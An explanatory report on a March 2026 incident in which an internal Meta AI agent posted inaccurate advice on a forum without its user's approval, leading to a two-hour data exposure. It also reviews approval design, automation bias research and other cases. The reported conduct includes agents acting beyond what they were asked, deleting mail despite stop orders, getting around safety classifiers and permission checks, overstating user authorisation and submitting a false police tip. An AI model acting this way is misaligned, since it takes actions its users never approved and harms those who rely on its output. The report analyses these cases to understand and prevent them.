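# The March 2026 SEV1 Data Exposure at Meta Involving an Internal AI Agent

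## What happened, and where the account comes from

In the second week of March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted wrong technical advice on an internal discussion forum without the approval of the engineer using it. Another employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours Meta employees could open company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta rated the event SEV1, the second-highest level on its incident severity scale. The technology news site The Information first reported the incident the following week under the headline "Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert", and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it.

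Meta has not published its internal incident report, so the public account relies on one newsroom's reading of it, a few short statements from Meta, and many retellings by other outlets, which differ in places.

### AI agents and OpenClaw

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software tools that let it take actions, such as searching a code base or publishing a message. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program around the model runs the tool and returns the result. The model then writes its next request based on that result. This repeats until the task ends or something interrupts it.

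Many of these steps only read information, while a write action changes something that others can see or use, for example by posting, editing or deleting. Developers can add an approval step, which makes the software wait for a person's permission before it takes a write action. A chatbot with no tools hardly needs one, because its user has to copy the answer to a forum by hand and can decide then whether to post it.

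OpenClaw, the product to which Meta compared its own agent, is an open-source personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026. Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, attributed its appeal to its reputation as an AI that "actually does things". According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, OpenClaw gave agents wide freedom with few guardrails, and its popularity pushed larger companies to release versions that businesses might find acceptable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told his company's March conference that every company needed an "OpenClaw strategy". The comparison shows what kind of tool the Meta engineer was using but not what it had permission to do, since a company that builds such an agent for its own staff can set its own limits.

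### The event in order

The incident began when a Meta employee (the asker) posted a technical question on an internal forum, according to the incident report and internal messages that The Information saw. TechCrunch, retelling The Information's story, described posting such questions as standard practice. No source gives the subject of the question.

A software engineer (the requesting engineer) then used an in-house agent to analyze the question, and the agent replied to it in the forum. According to The Information's account of the internal messages, the agent posted the reply without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that only the requesting engineer was supposed to see the reply. The post carried a notice that it came from an automated system.

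Someone then acted on the advice. TechCrunch, Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* and Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) all say it was the person who had posted the question, while The Verge wrote only of "an employee". The three outlets that identify the person were all retelling The Information, so their agreement amounts to one account, but no other source contradicts it.

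The public accounts do not specify which system, setting or command was involved in the asker's change, or explain how the advice was wrong. Engadget described a "domino effect" between the asker's action and the exposure, and added that, according to Meta's internal report, unspecified issues besides the bad advice also contributed to the breach.

The result was an exposure, meaning that people without authorization could open the data, not necessarily that anyone opened or misused it. TechCrunch wrote of "massive amounts" of data, but no source gives a figure or the number of employees who could have looked. The Verge and Privacy Guides give the duration as almost two hours. TechCrunch rounds this to two hours, and only ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives "over two hours". "Almost two hours" has the better support, but none of the accounts explains whether Meta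 measured from the asker's change or from some later point.

The Verge reported that Meta has since resolved the issue. No account covers how Meta did so, who noticed the exposure, or whether an automatic alarm or a person flagged it.

### Agents inside Meta in early 2026

The requesting engineer was doing what Meta's management wanted its staff to do. In January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his senior executives drew up a plan code-named Project OT, for "Organisation Transformation". Reuters described it in August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), citing internal documents and people who knew the project. Under the plan, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller human teams would oversee the virtual workers. Executives explored cuts of up to 60 percent in many teams. In May, Meta laid off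 10 percent of its employees and called off planning for a second round.

By then, staff had several internal tools. The Wall Street Journal reported on them in an article that Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO* quotes at length. One was My Claw, a personal agent that could access an employee's chat logs and work files and contact colleagues, or their agents, on the employee's behalf. Calcalist, drawing on the same reporting, wrote that My Claw ran on employees' own computers and could also read their email. Another tool, Second Brain, let employees index project documents and ask questions about them. An agent for Zuckerberg himself, still in development, fetched answers he would otherwise have had to get through layers of staff.

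Employees were under pressure to use AI tools. Their use had become a factor in performance reviews, according to the Journal's sources, and employees filled the internal message board with posts about new uses they had found. Management also encouraged training sessions and frequent hackathons. Meta's interest in agents that talk to one another also extended outside the company. On 11 March, in the same week as the incident, the Associated Press reported that Meta was buying Moltbook, a social network built exclusively for AI agents. Fortune ran the story as *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026).

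In this setting, writing to colleagues on a user's behalf was a normal feature of an agent. The March post was unusual because, according to The Information, the user had not approved it.

No source names the agent involved or the language model it ran on. Nobody with knowledge of the incident has linked it to My Claw, although that tool could send messages and its name resembles OpenClaw's. Meta's spokesperson placed the agent "within a secure development environment", which may or may not fit a tool that runs on employees' own machines. An "in-house" agent also does not necessarily run on a model that Meta built. Second Brain was an in-house tool too, and according to Calcalist it ran on Anthropic's Claude.

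As early as March, Meta's infrastructure teams raised concerns about the growing volume of AI-generated code, and one internal post warned of "reliability warning signs", according to TechSpot's summary of the Reuters findings. An April post said that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Other internal posts said that major technical and security incidents had risen 40 percent over the previous year, and that the time employees spent responding to them had risen 70 percent. Meta declined to comment to Reuters on those figures. The figures give context for the SEV1 incident but do not explain it. The April warning concerned agents that made disruptive changes themselves, whereas in the March incident a person made the change.

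### Who saw what

Jyoti Mann based her story in The Information on the incident report and internal messages. No other outlet has claimed to have seen either. The order of events, from the question to the unapproved reply, therefore depends on her reading of documents that outsiders cannot check. Her account still has a strong basis, because the documents came from inside Meta and the company has confirmed the incident without publicly disputing the sequence.

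The Verge obtained a longer statement from Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton, who described the agent as similar in nature to OpenClaw, repeated Meta's line that "no user data was mishandled", and argued that the agent had only answered a question. Meta also confirmed to Axios that an in-house agent had posted advice without an employee's approval, and said it had no evidence that any employee accessed the data. Axios cited The Information, rather than Meta, for the step in between, in which a second employee acted on the advice and exposed the data. ITPro also refers to a comment that Meta gave The Guardian. These statements all come from the company whose conduct is in question, so their appearance in several outlets is not independent confirmation.

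Most other coverage retells The Information, The Verge or both. These retellings are useful because they pass on details from The Information's subscriber-only article, including the further issues in the incident report, but they also introduce discrepancies. Engadget credits an unnamed source with saying there was no evidence that anyone took advantage of the exposure or made the data public. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* credits the same statement to Meta's spokesperson. Engadget is probably right, since it separates the two speakers and credits the spokesperson only with the sentence about mishandled data, as does the opening of The Information's story. The attribution matters because only an official assurance commits the company.

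### The date

Several records date the incident to 18 March 2026. *Incident 1471* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists that as the incident date. ai-era.pages.dev's *Meta Sev 1 AI Agent Breach* reports that Meta declared the SEV1 that day. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, also files its entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), under 18 March.

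The date in the AI Incident Database entry is almost certainly that of the news, not of the event. The Information published its story on or about 18 March, and in it Mann wrote that the episode had occurred "last week", which means 9 to 15 March if weeks start on Monday. The Verge also wrote "last week", and the database holds a copy of that article, so the entry's date conflicts with its own source. TechCrunch, in its retelling, wrote that Meta had bought Moltbook "just last week". The Associated Press story on that purchase dates from 11 March, so TechCrunch was writing in the week of 16 March, which roughly supports the same dating. No source gives the exact day or hour of the episode.

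The table sorts the main facts by source. The second row lists details that other outlets took from The Information without making clear whether those details came from the incident report, the internal messages or a person.

| Source | What rests on it |
|---|---|
| Incident report and internal messages, as The Information described them | An employee posted a technical question; an engineer had an in-house agent analyze it; the agent posted a reply without approval; unspecified further issues contributed to the breach (through Engadget) |
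| The Information, through retellings | The asker acted on the advice; the exposure lasted almost two hours; Meta rated it SEV1 |
| Meta spokesperson | The incident happened; "no user data was mishandled"; the agent did nothing beyond posting an answer (to The Verge); Meta has no evidence that employees accessed the data (to Axios) |
| Unnamed source, through Engadget | No evidence that anyone took advantage of the exposure or made the data public |
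| Unknown | The exact day; the agent and its model; the question and the advice; the change the asker made; the kind and amount of data; how many employees could open it; who found the exposure and how Meta closed it |

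## How the agent came to post without approval

The engineer asked the agent to analyze a forum question, which it could do without posting anything. To reply publicly, the agent had to use a tool that writes to the forum, and nothing stopped that tool from running.

### From the request to the public reply

When a user makes a request such as "analyze this question", the model starts with the user's words and a list of the tools it can use. It makes a plan, then calls tools to open the thread and look up related code or documents. Once it has enough material, it writes the analysis, which it can return privately to the user. To reply publicly, it has to make one more tool call that specifies the thread and the text to publish.

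No source describes how Meta's agent posted the reply, but it must have had access to the forum and used credentials that the forum accepted. Credentials are the account details or access tokens that identify who is acting. Some agents use their user's credentials, so their posts appear under the user's name, while others have their own account. The notice that marked the reply as automated could appear under either kind of account, so it is unclear whether the asker saw a colleague's name on the advice.

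If the agent used the engineer's credentials, the forum had no basis for rejecting the post, because the engineer was allowed to write there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions someone has authorized. The forum checks the account, so some other part of the software has to check whether the engineer wanted this particular post.

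In the program, a call that searches the forum looks much like one that posts in it. But if an agent reads the wrong thread, its user just loses a little time, whereas if it posts a wrong answer, other people can act on it before the user has looked at it. Deleting the post afterwards does not undo what they did. Developers therefore often let agents read freely but check what they write. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a scheme for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review them later. Most other actions, including calls to outside tools, go through a check first. This would normally include a forum post.

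### What could have let the post through

At least five causes fit an unapproved post, and they would call for different repairs.

| Possible cause | How the post would have happened | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | The software ran every posting call at once | Fits the accounts, but no source confirms it |
| Approval step switched off | The engineer or an administrator had chosen a mode that skips it | Fits the accounts, but no source mentions such a mode |
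| Instruction ignored | Someone had told the agent in words to ask first, and it posted anyway | No source mentions such an instruction |
| Ambiguous request | The engineer's wording left room for a reply in the thread | Nobody has published the wording |
| Standing permission | An earlier "always allow" or a company-wide setting covered forum posts | Fits the accounts, if "without approval" means approval of this one post |

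The record does not fully exclude any of the five explanations, but it does exclude two simpler ones. Engadget wrote that the engineer "did not direct" the agent to respond, so the engineer did not plainly ask for a post. The Information wrote that the agent posted "without approval", so the engineer did not carelessly approve a draft. Carelessness could still have played a part earlier, if someone tired of approval requests had turned them off.

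Shopifreaks' retelling, *Meta's rogue AI agent triggered a two-hour security breach* (2026), says the engineer involved responded to the incident by calling for a rule that agents must request explicit permission before acting on behalf of users. This is some evidence that the approval step was missing or optional, since the call would make little sense if Meta's software already forced every agent to ask. The evidence is weak because the article does not make clear which of the two engineers it means.

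The Verge reported that the reply was meant only for the engineer who requested it, and that it was unclear whether the engineer planned to post it. These statements are compatible because the engineer could have wanted to receive the answer privately and then post it. If the engineer had meant only to read the analysis, the asker would never have seen the wrong advice, but if the engineer had meant to paste it into the thread, the same incident might have happened a few minutes later unless someone had checked the answer and found the error.

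### Three ways to keep an agent from posting

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction in the prompt (the text the model receives), such as "do not post" or "ask me first". This makes an unapproved post less likely, but the program will still run any posting call the model writes. The safeguard therefore works only if the model follows the instruction every time.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to review her email and recommend what to delete and what to archive. She told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages anyway. Privacy Guides reports that it kept going after she told it several times to stop. In a post on 23 February, she wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*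 reports that she called the incident a "rookie mistake".

Neither Yue's original instruction nor her later orders to stop removed the agent's ability to delete mail, because both were only text for the model to take into account. Software that required her confirmation for each deletion would have stopped the agent at the first message. Her case does not show what caused the March post. She was using OpenClaw itself on her own inbox and had given an explicit instruction, whereas nobody has reported one in the March incident.

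An approval step enforced by software works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. With such a step in the March case, the program would have held the posting call, shown the engineer the draft and the destination thread, and posted only if the engineer approved. The engineer could still have approved the post in good faith without testing the advice, since the step requires only permission to post, and the wrong advice would then have gone up anyway. The Verge observed that a person might have done more testing before sharing the information. An approval step would have given the engineer an opportunity to do that testing without requiring it.

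The strictest design gives the agent no permission to post. This follows from least privilege, the security rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. To analyze a question, the agent only needs to read the thread. It could then return its answer to the engineer, who would have to paste it into the forum by hand. Under this design, the agent could not have posted even if the engineer had switched off a setting or the agent had misread the request.

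An agent without permission to post cannot do some of the work Meta wanted from agents, such as contacting colleagues for its user, as My Claw could. A company can reduce this problem by granting the permission per task, so that the agent has the posting tool only when a user has asked for a message. For the March request, this would have been the best of the three designs, because the engineer had not asked for anything that required a post. An approval step is more practical for an agent whose job includes writing to people, but its value depends on how carefully people use it.

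### Would Meta's own rule have caught it?

Less than five months before the incident, Meta had published security guidance for people who build agents. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent carries out the attacker's wishes. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

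- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, either through human approval or through another reliable check.

The reasoning is that a serious attack usually needs all three elements. In Meta's example, a spam email contains hidden instructions (A), the agent has access to the user's private mail (B), and it can send that mail to the attacker (C). The attack fails if any one of these is missing. Meta suggests, among other fixes, having a person validate each draft before the agent sends it. The same control would have held back the March post.

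It is doubtful that the rule would have required that control in March. The agent clearly had property C, since a new forum post is a change of state. It may well have had B, although Meta has said only that it was in "a secure development environment". The result therefore depends on whether a question from a colleague counts as an untrustworthy input, which would give the agent A. One of Meta's hypothetical examples suggests that it does not. In that example, an internal coding agent can access and change production systems with as few human interventions as possible, and it satisfies the rule by filtering its data sources by author. A question from a Meta employee would probably pass such a filter. The forum agent would then have had at most two of the properties, and the rule would have let it post unsupervised.

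The rule can also be read more strictly. Employees paste error messages and text from outside the company into technical questions, and an attacker could plant instructions there. If Meta had therefore treated the forum as untrustworthy, and the agent also had access to sensitive systems, the rule would have required supervision. That supervision would have caught the March post, but only as a side effect of guarding against attackers. No source suggests that anyone attacked the agent.

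Meta itself warns in its guidance that satisfying the rule does not sufficiently protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It also mentions users who blindly confirm a warning. The incident therefore does not refute the rule, which Meta wrote for a different danger. Least privilege was the directly relevant principle, because the agent could post when its task was to analyze. No source reports whether Meta applied the rule or least privilege to this agent.

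Anthropic's account of its auto mode, which replaces most human approvals with an automated check, lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake about what an action will affect, prompt injection, and a model that pursues a goal of its own. An overeager agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. From what is public, the March post best fits overeagerness. Anthropic's check treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. By that standard, a request to analyze a question would not authorize the agent to post an answer publicly.

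### How often people approve without looking

The best public figures on approval are Anthropic's for Claude Code, where programmers are mostly asked to approve commands and file changes. They show how people treat approval requests in general, but are not direct evidence about Meta's staff.

Users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's description of auto mode, and 97 percent by August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so a high rate does not by itself prove carelessness. But Anthropic also found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. People seem to look more carefully at larger, less frequent requests. An engineer might therefore pay more attention to a prompt showing a complete forum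 reply than to another request to run a command.

Anthropic measured carelessness directly through an experiment that a research vendor ran with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering too many requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

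The testers had less at stake than engineers working on their own systems, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. But the gap is large, and low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session. An approval step at Meta would have offered little protection if the requesting engineer had already clicked through dozens of prompts that day.

Many users avoid the approval prompts. Anthropic reported in August that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and that 62 percent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more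 autonomy. These figures make it quite plausible that the agent could post in March because someone had switched off the approval step or given it standing permission, but they cannot show that either was the cause.

Automated checks can mistake a user's request for consent to a dangerous action. Anthropic tested its check on 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions, and it missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR", or tidy up a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In a case like Meta's, a loosely worded request to "help with this question" could cause the same error with a forum post.

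### How often agents exceed a request

Measured rates of agents going too far range from under 0.01 percent to over 40 percent, because researchers count different things under different conditions.

The lowest figures come from system cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single stretches of model output). The model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the same ceiling for cases that included disabled permission checks. A commentary on that card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, adds that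 the model sometimes overstated what its user had authorized.

A long task can involve many completions. If each completion had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of including an act of circumvention, a task of 100 completions would have about a 1 percent chance of including one. A monitor that looked only for circumvention would not have counted the post by Meta's agent if the agent had no approval step to get around.

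Another Anthropic measurement is closer to the March case because it covers harmful actions that users had not explicitly asked for. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. An unrequested action as serious as deleting rows from a production database occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions with the automated check. The rates for ordinary use must be much lower, since all of these sessions had been flagged. Users also chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did.

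Rates are far higher in tests that put a model in a difficult position. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model took destructive actions in 18 to 25 percent of certain coding tests, compared with 40 to 48 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In these tests, the evaluators had written the beginning of the model's output. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for general releases were off.

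These rates can't be applied to Meta's agent, because no source names its model and nobody outside Meta knows how many requests such agents handled there. They do suggest that an agent used across a large company can behave well in nearly all of its work and still do more than it was asked fairly often.

### The false police tip and the Muse messages

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four other kinds of unintended behavior, all by Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

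Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police while "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and wrote in the tip form that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or send destructive content, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators.

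In both cases an agent published false information through a channel that was open to it, and no known instruction forbade the act. The police tip shows how easily a list of prohibitions can omit the action that later causes trouble. The assignments differed, because Anthropic had asked its model to perform tasks on webpages, which made filling in a form close to what it had requested, while the Meta engineer had asked only for an analysis. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviors in its report to "persistence", meaning the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. That explanation does not fit the tip, which Anthropic describes as example content, and nothing public indicates that Meta's agent had met an obstacle either.

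Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than ten weeks after the model sent it. The company then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Like a ban on posting, this removes the ability to act rather than relying on a better-worded instruction.

The second case involves Muse, the AI agent that Meta launched for consumers in September 2026. In November, Reuters reported on internal Meta posts about the agent (*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, carried by BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Employees had received messages about a childcare request they had not made and products they had not ordered. One man, who used Muse for fishing weather and tides, received the balances of two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. He feared the accounts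 were someone else's. Another employee received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

*Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that the out-of-context messages, including the bank balances, were confirmed hallucinations. A member of Meta's superintelligence team attributed them to built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. The Signal reminder raised a separate question about whether Muse needs users' permission to read notifications on Android phones. An employee said that it could read them by default, while a Meta spokesperson said that users must opt in.

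Muse wrote to its own users, so its messages, unlike the March post, did not bypass anyone's approval. But the case shows that an agent can surprise its user while following an instruction that the developer put into the product. If Meta had built its in-house agent to answer open forum questions, the requesting engineer would have seen the same unexpected reply, and the fault would have been in the product's design. No source reports or rules out such an instruction.

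## Why an engineer acted on an answer labelled as AI-written

The agent's post led to the exposure only after an engineer followed its advice. According to Meta, the engineer knew that an AI had written the post. Nik Kairinos, whose company RAIDS AI sells AI safety tools, told ITPro that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach" and needed only a human to trust its output.

### What the asker knew

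Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton gave The Verge two pieces of evidence for this: a disclaimer in the post's footer and "the employee's own reply on that thread". The Decoder, retelling The Information, also reports that the post carried an AI label, but Clayton is the only source for the reply.

It is not entirely clear whom Clayton meant by "the employee interacting with the system". He could have meant the engineer who started the agent and therefore knew it was an AI. But a footer and a reply in the thread make more sense as evidence of what the employee who asked the original question knew, and Clayton then referred to "the engineer that acted on that".

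Nobody has published the disclaimer or the reply. A disclaimer that only identified the answer as AI-written would have given the asker less reason to hesitate than one that warned of errors. The reply shows that the asker knew the source by the time they wrote it, but it shows that they knew when they made the change only if they replied first.

The asker may also have assumed that a colleague had read the answer before it was posted, though no source reports what the asker assumed. On a forum where people share what their AI tools produce, somebody may well have looked over a labelled answer and found it useful before posting it. Nobody had reviewed this answer, because the agent posted it without approval, but a footer naming only the author would not have shown that.

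Even an asker who knew all this would not have known that the answer was wrong. If an agent is usually right, an AI label is only weak evidence against an answer, and an engineer who rejected every labelled answer would have no use for the agent. To avoid the mistake, the asker needed a reason to doubt this particular advice.

### How wrong advice can look right

The public accounts call the advice inaccurate without explaining the error. Language models generally produce wrong answers the same way as right ones, by writing text that fits the question and the material they have been given. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies relevant to the AI tools that organizations offer to customers and staff. They point out that correct and invented answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent, so a reader has to check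 the content to find an error.

Technical advice can also be right in general but wrong for one company's systems. In a hypothetical case, a program cannot read a data table, and an agent recommends a setting that gives it access. The engineer changes the setting and the program runs, which makes the advice look better. But the setting may also have opened the table to hundreds of other employees, and the engineer would see no sign of that.

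People are much worse at catching errors that break a rule than at catching simple slips. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 online workers were given tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure described as correct or incorrect "according to the AI", although the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82 percent of the misspelled numbers and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required applying definitions from the tutorial, even though those definitions were at the bottom of every screen. The participants were not engineers, but an engineer checking advice about an unfamiliar system faces a similar problem, because advice can look right in every word and still break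 a rule the engineer does not have in mind.

Down's *Meta AI agent's instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees* (2026), published in The Guardian, quotes one explanation of why an agent would break such a rule. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who builds AI for offensive use, argued that an engineer with two years at a company has built up a sense of "what matters, what breaks at 2am", what downtime costs and which systems touch customers. The engineer keeps this in long-term memory even when not thinking about it. O'Reilly said an agent has none of it unless someone puts it in the prompt, and even then it starts to fade because the context window, the text a model can consider at one time, is limited.

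This understates what current agents can look up. They can take in hundreds of pages at once and search for more while they work. Meta's Second Brain and My Claw already had access to internal documents and chat logs. An agent with similar access could have read past incident reports or a list of the systems that hold user data. Fading also mainly affects long sessions, and analyzing one forum question is usually a short task.

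The rest of O'Reilly's argument is more convincing. An agent can retrieve only what somebody has written down, and much of what engineers know about a fragile system is undocumented. The agent also has to search in the right place. If it is asked a narrow technical question, it may never check who else can read the data, whereas an engineer who once spent a night repairing that system would probably think of that immediately. O'Reilly's explanation is plausible but untested, because no source describes the agent's tools or what it read.

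A Meta spokesperson stressed to The Guardian that a human could also give erroneous advice. That is true, but a colleague who does not know the answer will often not reply or will admit to guessing. An agent that answers every question does not give the asker these signs of uncertainty.

O'Reilly's argument also does not explain why the asker followed the advice. The asker worked at Meta too and presumably had some of the experience O'Reilly describes.

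### Automation bias

This kind of mistake is usually called automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. The asker made an error of commission, and possibly also one of omission if the agent's answer left out a side effect that the asker then overlooked.

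It is harder to establish whether the asker was biased in this sense. Following advice that is usually right can be sensible, but it becomes a bias when someone ignores a warning sign or skips a check that the situation called for. No source reports whether there was a warning sign, whether the asker tested anything, or whether they were in a hurry. Even knowing that they were in a hurry would not settle the question. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that some experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less.

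People can believe a label that says AI wrote a message and still be swayed just as much by the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label had no significant effect on that shift or on how accurate people thought the message was. Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written than when they were labelled as human-written.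 The 2025 study also measured opinions on policy, which are very different from decisions to follow technical instructions.

Some disclaimers also ask the reader to check the answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 online workers answer hard logic questions from a law school admission test, then showed them AI advice and let them answer again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the user's full context. When wrong advice contradicted their first answer, people kept that answer 44 percent of the time without the reminder and 56 percent of the time with it, so those who saw the reminder still switched to the wrong advice in 44 percent of such cases. On a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, the effect was smaller and mostly not significant. Bo, Wan and Anderson also expect a fixed disclaimer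 to become less effective as people get used to it, which matters for a footer that staff may see many times a day.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) found that the warning had no effect. The trial randomly assigned 186 medical students to receive diagnostic advice with or without it. After reading advice that contradicted their own diagnosis, 15.9 percent changed it with the warning and 15.3 percent without. The students gave the advice little weight to begin with, so the warning had little trust to reduce, and the trial is weaker evidence about readers who depend on the tool.

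Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. They add that an organization's promotion of a tool can suppress the skepticism its disclaimer is meant to create. At Meta, the agent's post carried a disclaimer, but management was also pressing staff to use AI.

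### Whether expertise protects

Bad AI advice can mislead professionals working in their own field, as well as online workers on unfamiliar tasks. Some of the best evidence on professionals comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to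 NEJM Clinician.

The trial shows that trained professionals follow wrong advice even when they are free to ignore it. The comparison group received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, so the trial does not establish that the professionals would have done better with no advice. Part of the gap between the groups may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The very experienced radiologists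 did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still misrated more than half of those mammograms.

Other studies suggest such experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when domain experts worked on tasks that matched their real jobs, perhaps because people check more when they have a reason to get the answer right.

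The asker falls somewhere between these groups. They were a professional doing real work, which should have made them more careful than a paid test participant. But they had asked for help, so they were probably not an expert on this point and would probably have found the answer hard to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that juniors and non-specialists more often agree with incorrect AI output, and that people defer more as the output gets harder to verify.

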